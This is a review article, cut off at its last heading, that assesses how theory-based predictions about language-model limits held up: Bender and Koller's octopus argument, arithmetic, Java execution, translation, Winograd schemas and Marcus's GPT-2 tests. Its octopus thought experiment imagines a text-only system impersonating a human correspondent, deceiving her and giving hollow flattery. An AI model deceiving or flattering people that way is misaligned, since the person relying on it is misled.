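# How Well Did Cognitive Scientists' Predictions About the Limits of Language Models Hold Up?

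## What was predicted, and how a prediction can be checked

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. The leading ones are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers tune using more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models.

Linguists, psychologists and philosophers had opinions about language models long before good ones existed. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same five words in reverse order. English speakers hear only the first version as grammatical. Chomsky argued that since presumably neither had ever occurred in English conversation, a statistical model would have to reject both on the same grounds, so being grammatical could not be a matter of statistics. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love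 the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) traces similar claims over the following decades. As late as 2011, Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent neural networks, which read text one word after another, could ever be much more powerful than a model of neighbouring word pairs.

Claims like these are theory-based forecasts. The author starts from an account of mind, language or computation and derives a limit on what a machine will do. A trend-based forecaster instead extends a measured series, such as yearly test scores. Language models are now good enough to test many of the theory-based forecasts, though the result often depends on exactly what the author claimed and about which machine.

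### Predicting the next word

In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the remaining 78% over thousands of other continuations. (Strictly, models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To write, the program draws one word from this distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next position.

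Training runs the same step on text that people have already written. Suppose the real sentence continued with "women". The program measures the model's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. At 6%, the surprise is about 4.1 bits. For "students", at 3%, it would have been about 5.1 bits, and a model that was certain of the right word would score zero. The program then slightly adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, to make "women" less surprising in that place. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. A model trained only this way is a pure language model, also called a base model.

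Researchers can use the probabilities to examine what a model has learned, but they can mislead. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. For GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, Futrell and Mahowald give a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ for "Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ for "The ancient crustaceans expired". The ungrammatical string is some 64 times as probable because its words are more common. A fair test changes only the feature being tested, for example by checking whether the model gives more probability to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

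### Scaling and post-training

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computing power while keeping the basic method the same. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares three OpenAI models with nearly identical designs. The original GPT could attach simple labels to text but generally could not write a coherent passage. GPT-2 wrote reasonably well. GPT-3, trained with roughly 20,000 times as much computation as the original, was useful for a wide range of language tasks.

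Some of this improvement is predictable. Prediction error on unseen text falls along a smooth curve as models grow, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's overall score from small models that together used about 0.1% of its resources. But the curve can't be used to predict when a particular skill will appear. Bowman notes that a model will often consistently fail a task that a model trained the same way at five or ten times the scale does well. One model's failure is therefore weak evidence about the limits of the training method.

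Post-training is what developers do to make a model useful after training it to predict text. A pure language model continues a text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that such a model, asked for the capital of France, may reply with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions on the web tend to follow one another. Developers have three main remedies. They can show the model good answers to imitate, or train it towards answers that people prefer. They can also give it problems with checkable solutions, let it make many attempts, and reinforce whatever led to the right result.

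Rewarding a model for correct answers can change its scores a great deal. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero from a pure language model using only such rewards, with no demonstrations to copy. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

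It is harder to tell whether such training adds an ability or brings out one that was already there, and some verdicts depend on the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines post-training as the craft of "eliciting" powerful behaviour from a raw model, which suggests that the ability was already there. Verma's measurements also suggest this, though they come from small models and a small budget. After reward training, the model solved about two percentage points more problems at the first attempt, but the share it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three points. If that pattern is general, text prediction had already taught the skill, and a theorist who said it never could was wrong, even if only the post-trained system shows the skill reliably. If reward training supplies something new, the theorist may still be right about text prediction.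 R1-Zero's jump in average score does not settle the question, because it does not show how often the original model would have succeeded given many tries.

### Three ideas about mind and language

Most of the claims grew out of one of three ideas. One is that thought works by applying rules to symbols. On this view, the mind holds discrete items, such as SANDY, LOVES and KIM, and combines them by operations that work whatever the items are, much as algebra works for any x and y. This would explain why anyone who understands "Sandy loves Kim" also understands "Kim loves Sandy", an example that the linguist Christopher Potts gave to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. A neural network has no built-in slots for symbols, only numbers that shift by degrees, so defenders of the theory expect it to be inconsistent, getting one of those sentences right and the other wrong. The idea was close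 to orthodoxy. In 2011 Tenenbaum and colleagues wrote of a "strong consensus" that thought needs symbols and structures. In spring 2022, 51% of the language-technology researchers in a survey that Bowman reports still agreed that some important real-world problems would require strong built-in structure designed by experts.

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition also argue that much of grammar is innate. In their view, children master their language so quickly, and from such limited evidence, that they must start with a universal grammar, an inborn set of constraints on what a human language can be. A general-purpose learner without those constraints should therefore need far more data, and should learn "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language uses, as readily as real ones. Chomsky and two co-authors made the second claim in the *New York Times* in 2023, and Bowers and Mitchell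 still defend it in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). Futrell and Mahowald disagree, arguing in their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), that neural networks do have leanings that suit human language, but that these are soft and come from many sources, unlike the firm grammatical constraints Chomsky's school proposed.

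The remaining idea is that meaning requires contact with the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pointed out that nobody could learn what Chinese words mean from a dictionary that defines them only in Chinese. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook, without understanding any of the exchange. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply this idea to language models. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to bring about by using them. On this account, a system trained only on words has nothing to learn that relation from.

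### What makes a claim checkable

To be checkable, a claim needs a task and a kind of system, and ideally a date and a pass mark. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus told the *New York Times* that language systems were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose." Bender and Koller quote the remark as an example of proper caution. It is cautious, but it gives no test for when it would stop being true. Marcus later made dated bets. Everaert and colleagues had made a claim in 2015 that included both a task and a kind of system. As Futrell and Mahowald report, they wrote that statistical methods would be fundamentally unable to tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless somebody first built formal structure into those methods.

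| | Marcus, 2018 | Everaert and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "truly understanding" prose | telling a good question from a bad one of the same type |
| Kind of system | the language systems of the day | statistical learners without built-in grammar |
| Date | none | none needed, since the limit is meant to be permanent |
| Pass mark | none | implied: the good question should score better |

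Even the sharper claim is imprecise. Everaert and colleagues don't specify a number of sentence pairs or an error rate. Their exception for built-in structure also leaves room to dispute what counts as built in. The linguists Rawski and Heinz, for instance, say that a neural network's learning biases are specific to its architecture, which would make the network less of a general-purpose learner than it looks. Futrell and Mahowald reply that by this standard every possible learner is specialised.

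One clear success by a qualifying system refutes a claim that something is impossible in principle, but no number of failures proves it, because a later system could still succeed. Futrell and Mahowald warn against judging today's models by the old word-counting models that Chomsky had in view. They also warn against the mistake of treating the limits of current research as limits in principle, which they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption".

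Careless citation causes a similar problem. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that reading-comprehension systems did much worse when distracting text was added to the passages. The best system they tried scored 39 out of 100 on the harder of their two test sets. A 2019 system scored 69 on the same set, but *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) documents that researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state three facts, which also help in judging a forecast: what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it.

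### Four verdicts

Each claim in the cases that follow receives one of four verdicts:

- Failed: a system of the kind the author named did what the author said it could not.
- Held: the best current systems of that kind still show the limit when someone tests them.
- Narrowed: the claim survives, but only for fewer systems or by a stricter standard than the author first stated.
- Untestable: no observable behaviour would count against it.

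A verdict of "held" is always provisional, for the reason just given, and a claim marked "untestable" may still be true. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, describes two camps. One rules out understanding from the start because the models lack some necessary condition, and the other holds that a system which behaves as if it understands does understand. No test result could change the first camp's view. Bowman makes a related point about Bender and Koller, whose central argument makes no prediction about how a model will perform on tasks that take place wholly in text. By their definition, a flawless translation program that had built a rich internal picture of the world from text alone would still be working without meaning. But Bender and Koller also made a testable prediction, about a simple sum.

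A recurring difficulty in checking these predictions is that the systems changed while people were arguing about them. Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system "trained only on the task of string prediction", and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses much the same definition. That definition fit GPT-3, but the systems most people now use have also been trained with demonstrations, human preferences and rewards, and many can handle images, search the web or run code. Bowman observed in 2023 that such additions make the description "nothing but next-word predictors" literally false.

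A claim such as "language models cannot judge grammar when asked" can hold for pure language models but fail for post-trained ones. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that pure language models seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked directly, although researchers can infer this knowledge from the models' probabilities. Post-trained models can answer such questions. Futrell and Mahowald asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a question of this sort, about sentences with the invented word "glart", and its reply matched the intended answer.

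The fairest rule is to judge a prediction by the kind of system its author named. A chatbot's success does not by itself refute a claim about text prediction alone, unless the author or someone repeating the claim applied it to chatbots or to AI in general. The usual verdict in those cases is Narrowed.

### Which claims get collected

Every case has a named author, a dated public source and some later evidence that bears on it. These conditions exclude hearsay and vague memories of what "everyone" used to think, but they also bias the sample towards failed predictions. People save the quotation when a machine contradicts a confident prediction, but they rarely return to an article from 2015 to point out that a difficulty its author expected did appear. Futrell and Mahowald's history of the field is partly a collection of sceptics whom later models proved wrong, which suits their aim of showing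 how far the models exceeded expectations. The proportion of Failed verdicts in such a collection therefore can't be used to estimate how often theorists are wrong.

A bias in the research literature, in contrast, can make a limit seem to persist well after newer models have overcome it. Bowman notes that researchers deliberately retest a model's successes on each new generation, but not its failures. In a random sample of ten analysis papers from one 2021 conference, none examined a model newer than summer 2019, and the median gap between a model's release and the published analysis was nearly three years. A verdict of Held therefore needs a recent test on a strong system of the right kind.

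## Learning meaning from text alone: Bender and Koller's octopus

The simple sum comes from an appendix to the paper that Bender and Koller presented on 7 July 2020 at the main annual conference on computational linguistics. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University. They objected to researchers and journalists writing that models such as GPT-2 or Google's BERT "understand" language. They claimed that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets and whatever its design.

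### From a definition to an octopus

Bender and Koller's argument depends on how they define form, meaning and understanding. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the communicative intent i. With "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window in a place that speaker and listener share. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

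Bender and Koller add a further relation, C, between expressions and their conventional meanings, the part of meaning that stays the same from one use to the next. Knowing the conventional meaning may not be enough for a listener to work out the speaker's intent. For example, someone who hears that a photographer asked a person to "do a Napoleon" has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside the coat. Both relations connect language to something outside it, and a language model's training data contains only the language.

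Bender and Koller then predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect its words to the world. This prediction about behaviour makes the paper checkable, whereas Searle thought his man with the rulebook could answer perfectly and still understand nothing.

In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since it only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refer to, so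 it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said about similar-sounding messages. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't give her useful advice, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

Bender and Koller also cite evidence about children. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and in one experiment infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief contact with a live speaker but not from television or radio. This is good evidence that children need more than exposure to speech, but much weaker evidence about a program that reads trillions of words and learns by a different method.

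Four statements in the paper are specific enough to check:

- A system in O's position could not give useful advice about the bear.
- Completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond GPT-2 and, Bender and Koller argue, beyond "any pure LM".
- A model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs and outputs, could not work out what a program would output.
- If models trained only to predict text in two separate languages came to translate as accurately as systems trained on paired translations, this would "seem" to contradict the thesis.

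### Three plus five

Bender and Koller ran their arithmetic test in December 2019 on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In five attempts at continuing "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 answered seven, six, ten and five, and once closed the quotation marks and continued with a story. Bender and Koller treat arithmetic as a small external world to which a system must connect its words, so on their account the theory predicts this failure.

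OpenAI published strong evidence against the wider claim in May 2020, before the conference. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2 but was still a pure language model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers gave it 2,000 random problems for each kind of sum and counted only exact answers. The table shows its accuracy at addition. The figures for the condition without examples are those listed in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

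| Digits in each number | No solved examples in the prompt | Several solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 9.3% |

GPT-3 seems to have calculated its answers rather than recalled them from its training data. The OpenAI researchers searched that data for their three-digit problems, written either with a plus sign or with the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They could have missed problems laid out in other ways, such as in a column. But GPT-3's mistakes also suggest calculation, since it often failed to carry a 1. The philosophical commentary *Imitating Imitation* adds that no text is likely to list all the possible three-digit sums.

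GPT-3 was inconsistent at arithmetic, though. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, notes that accuracy was higher on problems whose numbers appeared more often in ordinary text, and that GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321 but failed on less familiar long numbers. This is a fair criticism of GPT-3's arithmetic, but the prediction was that no pure language model could complete a one-digit sum.

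GPT-3 solved 76.9% of two-digit additions with no solved examples in the prompt. This weakens another possible defense of Bender and Koller's argument, that such examples supplied something beyond form. Bender and Koller leave some room for that defense by suggesting that a cue such as "tl;dr", added to request a summary, itself expresses a relation of meaning.

The result depended on scale. OpenAI's next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time, so someone who had tested it could reasonably have thought the limit was holding. Later models succeeded at smaller sizes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models trained only to predict text, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and all of them scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition. Even GPT-2's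 design was capable of some arithmetic. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2 became accurate at four- and five-digit addition and subtraction after it was retrained on sums with the numbers split into digits, though multiplication remained hard.

The verdict is Failed. Bender and Koller had written "any pure LM", so one such model was enough to refute them.

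### Advice about a bear

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the bear scenario, in a prompt where a character called Robinson asks a survivalist what to do. In one completion, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and then run "faster to the store". In another, it was to place the sticks over one's head, which would stop the heart and remove all fear. Bender and Koller explain that GPT-2 had learned which words appear with "bear" and "stick" but not what the words mean.

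The blogger Gwern Branwen tried Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3 soon afterwards. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, an analysis of the dispute, the researcher Julian Michael reports that GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, "with some cajoling", gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael doesn't think this settles much, because Branwen had to design the prompt carefully and the training data almost certainly included advice on handling wild animals. The bear was supposed to test whether O could deal with something new.

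The octopus, O, hears two people chatting on two islands, while GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the web, where people discuss bears, sticks and weapons at length. Bender and Koller say the amount of text is irrelevant, since O can listen for as long as it likes. They argue that people keep forming new intents, so a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding. GPT-3's results on addition suggest that it isn't, because the model answered problems it had almost certainly never seen, using methods nobody had programmed in.

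During the conference Bender wrote that the point was "to show what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input", not whether O could fool A. In her slides for a later talk, however, she used GPT-2's replies as the octopus's lines and concluded that O "did not learn to communicate successfully" because it "did not learn meaning". If O's failure to communicate is evidence that it did not learn meaning, then a text-only system that gives good advice must count at least a little against the claim that such systems don't learn meaning.

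The verdict on the bear claim is Narrowed because a blogger's hand-steered samples are too little evidence to refute it. The claim survives in a narrower form, about situations unlike anything in the training text.

### Running Java programs

Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, so understanding Java means knowing what a program will output, which can be measured. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub and nothing else, and then has to execute a program. They call this test "ridiculous" and "patently unfair", and say that is their point, because the code does not contain the information the model would need.

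Bender and Koller also report an objection from colleagues based on unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works. For example, `assertEquals(square(3), 9)` raises an error unless the function returns 9. Most published tests presumably pass, so GitHub contains many inputs paired with their correct outputs. Bender and Koller concede that a model could conceivably learn Java's meaning from these tests, but say that its developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them, and that it would then have "partial grounding in addition to the form".

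Michael replies that a model needs no special equipment to run the function, because running it is part of predicting the text. A model that has read `assertEquals(square(3),` can best predict what comes next by working out the square of 3.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examine how much an ideal learner could work out from such hints. Their learner can check any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. They prove that if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as 2+6 does in plain arithmetic, these checks are enough for the learner to give two expressions the same representation exactly when they are equal. The learner does this by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and representing each expression by the first string with the same value.

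The method fails once a name can stand for different things. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages in which programs test whether a number n is less than a constant M, where M may be any whole number or infinity. A learner that has tried a million values of n, all smaller than M, still can't tell whether M is infinite or just larger than those values. Merrill and colleagues take this as support for Bender and Koller. But the proof concerns a learner that must be right about every language in the family, and a model could predict most real programs correctly without meeting that standard. A person who could run programs in these small languages but not look up M also couldn't tell whether M was infinite.

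Jin and Rinard (2023) ran an experiment closer to the original question in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language whose commands move a robot around a grid. Each of their 500,000 training texts showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program. They trained a model from scratch only to predict this text. Given 10,000 new sets of before-and-after grids, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of them.

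Jin and Rinard also tested whether the model kept track of the robot at each step, since the training text never showed the intermediate grids. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal numbers to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The best probe scored 82.3%. Because a probe might do the tracking itself, using only a record of the commands, they trained new probes on altered versions of Karel in which the commands had different effects. Those probes did worse, which suggests that the model's internal numbers reflected the real effects of the commands.

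This is good evidence that predicting text can teach a model how programs behave. It doesn't meet the conditions of the Java thought experiment, though, because every training text included inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller ruled out.

Language models have had mixed results in tests on ordinary code. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) gave a model with 137 billion parameters a short program and some worked examples, then asked for the output in a new case. The model was right less than 30% of the time. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) tested models with about 7 billion parameters, apparently without post-training, on a sample of CRUXEval, a later test made up of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Llama 2, a general model, scored 17.5%, while DeepSeek-Coder, which specialises in code, scored 45.5%. These scores are poor, but they are hard to reconcile with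 the claim that code contains no information on how to execute it.

Bender and Koller's diagnosis of what is missing seems to hold up better than their conclusion. Researchers at Meta trained a model on execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what a program does as it runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a comparison in which adding traces raised an 8-billion-parameter model's CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that the main version of Meta's model reached 85.0%. Seeing what programs do helps a lot, as the theory predicts.

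The strongest recent results come from post-trained systems, which are outside the claim. The researchers behind *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* gave seven configurations of current models 400 cases from longer programs, without letting them run any code. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted 93.0% of final outputs for inputs that made the program run briefly and 77.0% for inputs that made it run longer. With its written reasoning at the minimum setting, the same model scored 46.2% and about 33%. (An agent that may simply run the code has no such trouble: in a pilot for *Codoku* (2026), one solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks.)

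The Java claim is Narrowed. It may well be true of a collection of code with no tests, worked examples or comments that reveal an output, but none of these studies used such a collection. For the code that people publish, Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests mattered more than they expected.

### Translation without paired text

Developers usually train translation systems on millions of sentences paired with their translations. In 2018, Lample and colleagues showed that a system could learn to translate from separate collections of text in each language. Bender and Koller saw that this might challenge their thesis, because if meaning is what two translations share, a text-only model that translates well would seem to have learned it.

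Later researchers came close to meeting the condition. In *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021), they started a system with three example translations, then trained it by back-translation, in which the system translates text into the other language and learns from the resulting pairs in reverse. It then did as well as a system that had started with 2,048 examples.

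*The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (Garcia, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared text-only models with the best entries in WMT21, the 2021 round of an annual translation competition. The models had 8 billion parameters, learned by predicting missing or following words in unpaired text, and saw five example translations in the prompt. The table gives scores on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, for a model trained on English, German and Chinese.

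| Direction | Best WMT21 entry | Text-only model, best of 64 candidates | Text-only model, standard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 66.6 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| English to German | 76.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| Chinese to English | 70.0 | 68.9 | 65.3 |
| German to English | 76.9 | 75.5 | 74.5 |

The text-only model won into Chinese, practically tied into German, and lost into English from both languages. Its scores in the middle column are inflated, however, because Garcia and colleagues had the model write 64 candidate translations, used BLEURT to choose among them, and then graded the chosen one with BLEURT. With a standard search for the most likely translation, the model lost in all four directions, although a version trained only on English and Chinese still won narrowly into Chinese, at 67.0. For Icelandic, where they had far less text, the best supervised system won in both directions.

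Text that seems unpaired can also contain translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training data of Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that was not deliberately trained to translate. They found more than 30 million sentence pairs that were translations of each other, covering all 44 languages they checked. Only 0.34% of the training passages contained such a pair. But when they trained a model with 1 billion parameters without those pairs, its translations into English from French, German, Italian and Spanish dropped by 7.4 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point scale. At 8 billion parameters, the drop was only 2 to 3 points. Larger models seem to depend less on accidental translations, but the models in these experiments were all much smaller than PaLM.

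These pairs might not help Bender and Koller anyway, because a French sentence next to its English translation links two pieces of text to each other but not to the world. They also wrote that if text-only models did match supervised ones, a "perhaps surprising consequence" would be that accurate translation does not require understanding. Others, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, have held that good translation does require it. But Bender and Koller's answer makes either outcome compatible with their thesis, so the translation statement is Untestable as a claim about whether meaning can be learned from form.

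### How much grounding is enough

Bender and Koller say their arguments do not apply to a model that, besides plain text, learns from photographs or from reading-comprehension questions paired with correct answers, because such data goes beyond form. Human feedback plausibly goes beyond form too, since raters judge whether a chatbot's answers served the purpose of the request. Using the octopus to argue that today's chatbots understand nothing therefore goes further than the 2020 paper did.

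A system may need very little grounding to learn what words mean. Michael imagines that the octopus has learned from text where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but not what those scales are. It comes ashore and asks A to show it one example of each extreme. It can then use "lavender" correctly, even though no one has shown it that colour. Michael concludes that it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender accepted something close to this at the conference, writing that a learner with a "toe hold" can in principle combine that with the structure of language "to get a long ways". On this reading, text supplies most of what a learner needs, and the dispute is over the small remainder.

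Bender and Koller's general prediction, that a text-only system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, is harder to check because they never name the test. Koller agreed at the conference that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" such a system, but didn't say how long the conversation would have to be or what would count as passing. If a model passes one test, a defender of the prediction can always say the test wasn't sensitive enough. Michael points out that a reader who sets aside GPT-3's correct sums because they don't reveal understanding should also set aside GPT-2's wrong ones, which Bender and Koller offered as illustrations of a lack of understanding.

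The core claim, that meaning cannot be learned from form, is Untestable. If meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, a system trained only on language lacks it, whatever the system can do. The definition is still useful. Michael notes that a model trained on text stores what encyclopedias contain, what people commonly believe and what news outlets have claimed, with nothing to mark which of these is true. Anyone who wants true answers has to supply the notion of truth from outside, through further training or by checking the output.

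## Common-sense questions that models got wrong: Winograd schemas, Marcus and Davis, Hofstadter

Unlike Bender and Koller, other critics wrote down specific questions that they expected a text-only system to get wrong. The questions were ones any adult can answer, about things like spilled drinks and packed suitcases. The critics argued that a program that had learned only patterns in text would fail because it would know nothing about how drinks and suitcases behave.

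### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. He started from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". Only one word differs, so readers seem to rely on what they know about councils, demonstrators and violence.

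Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz define it as a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two and contain an ambiguity whose resolution "requires the use of world knowledge and reasoning". The word "requires" makes this a theory-based forecast, because it implies that no program could pass without such knowledge.

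The test shows one sentence of each pair, picked at random, and offers two answers. For example, one sentence says that a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it is too large, and the question is what is too large, the trophy or the suitcase. Guessing gives 50%, and people score about 95%. Picking the sentence at random defeats many tricks, such as always choosing the noun mentioned last, which is right for one sentence in each pair and wrong for the other. Levesque also excluded pairs that word association would give away. He ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

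*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened next. Its coauthors include Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote most of the published schemas. At the only contest, in 2016, six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems. Most entrants had programmed in only the knowledge that the published examples needed, so their programs did no better than chance on new ones. Quartz printed a sample of the schemas in *Easy questions that computers are terrible at answering* and expressed doubt that even Google had closed the gap with people.

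Three years after the contest, the gap had nearly closed. The table takes its dates from Kocijan and colleagues' history and its 2018 figure from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

| Date | System | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six contest entries | 58% | 60 pronoun problems, mostly from published writing |
| 2018 | First system better than chance on the original set | 57.1% | 285 original sentences |
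| May 2019 | Kocijan and co-workers | 72.5% | 273 of the original sentences |
| June 2019 | Liu and co-workers | 89.0% | Reworded schemas from an unreleased collection |
| November 2019 | Sakaguchi and co-workers | 90.1% | 273 of the original sentences |

The 2019 systems were neural networks that first learned to fill in missing words in a large amount of text. Their developers then trained them further on pronoun questions, so none was a pure language model. Sakaguchi's training set had about 44,000 questions written by crowd workers. GPT-3 was a pure language model, and OpenAI reported in 2020 that it scored 88.3% on the 273 sentences with no solved examples in the prompt. OpenAI's researchers found some of the schemas in its training data but judged that they made little difference to the score. The June 2019 score is also evidence against memorisation, because the designers had never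 published the test questions.

Kocijan and colleagues accept that they were wrong to assume that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do so too. But they do not accept that the successful systems have common sense. They cite Elazar and co-workers, who attributed the scores to lenient grading, leftover clues in the questions and leaks from the training data, and found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these. Trichelair's team found that word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one of them, a tree falls through a roof and "it" needs repairing, which people say much more often of roofs than of trees. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which changing the tense, swapping the gender or substituting a synonym disrupted the models' performance.

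These are good reasons to think that 90% overstated the models' knowledge, but weaker reasons to think they had none. A program that solved all 37 association sentences and guessed the rest would score about 57%, far below 90% and roughly what the 2018 system scored. As Kocijan and colleagues point out, Elazar's analysis also covered only systems that had been trained on such questions, and GPT-3 had not been.

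The verdict is Failed, because systems that had learned from text did what the schemas' designers thought such systems could not. This is true whether the systems had picked up some knowledge of the world from text or the schemas didn't require it.

Some people had expected programs to beat the Winograd Schema Challenge. Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, emailed Davis in February 2011 to warn that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did nothing to address understanding. Two months later the researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan, who built the first system to score far above chance, was a graduate student at the time. Kocijan and colleagues write that both warnings were correct. Hofstadter was right that programs would pass the test but less right about how.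 He expected engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence, whereas GPT-3 came close to the best score without any training aimed at pronouns.

### Marcus's questions for GPT-2

Marcus had a different theory of what was missing. In January 2020 he published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in the online magazine The Gradient. He treated GPT-2 as a test in an old dispute over whether minds need inborn structure or can learn nearly everything from experience, as the philosopher John Locke held. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites, but it had no built-in notion of a noun, an object, a place or a cause. If it could converse and reason, Marcus wrote, that would count heavily against the linguists who think sentences need tree structures.

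Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of sentences to complete. It continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it gave sensible languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. But it gave "Creole" for the Greek island of Mykonos and "English" for Hamburg. When the prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 made the total five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. On a small test of this kind that Marcus had presented a month earlier, GPT-2 was right about 20.6% of the time.

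Marcus concluded that predicting words is only one part of comprehension. Someone reading the trophies example also keeps track of what is on the table, and he wrote that this "lies outside the scope of GPT-2". He blamed the model's lack of inborn structure, whereas Bender and Koller blamed its lack of contact with the world. He called it "absurd" to excuse GPT-2 because it had seen no images, since people understand a six-word story about unworn baby shoes from the text alone. He took the results so far as a sign that the field should invest in other approaches.

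### The GPT-3 tests

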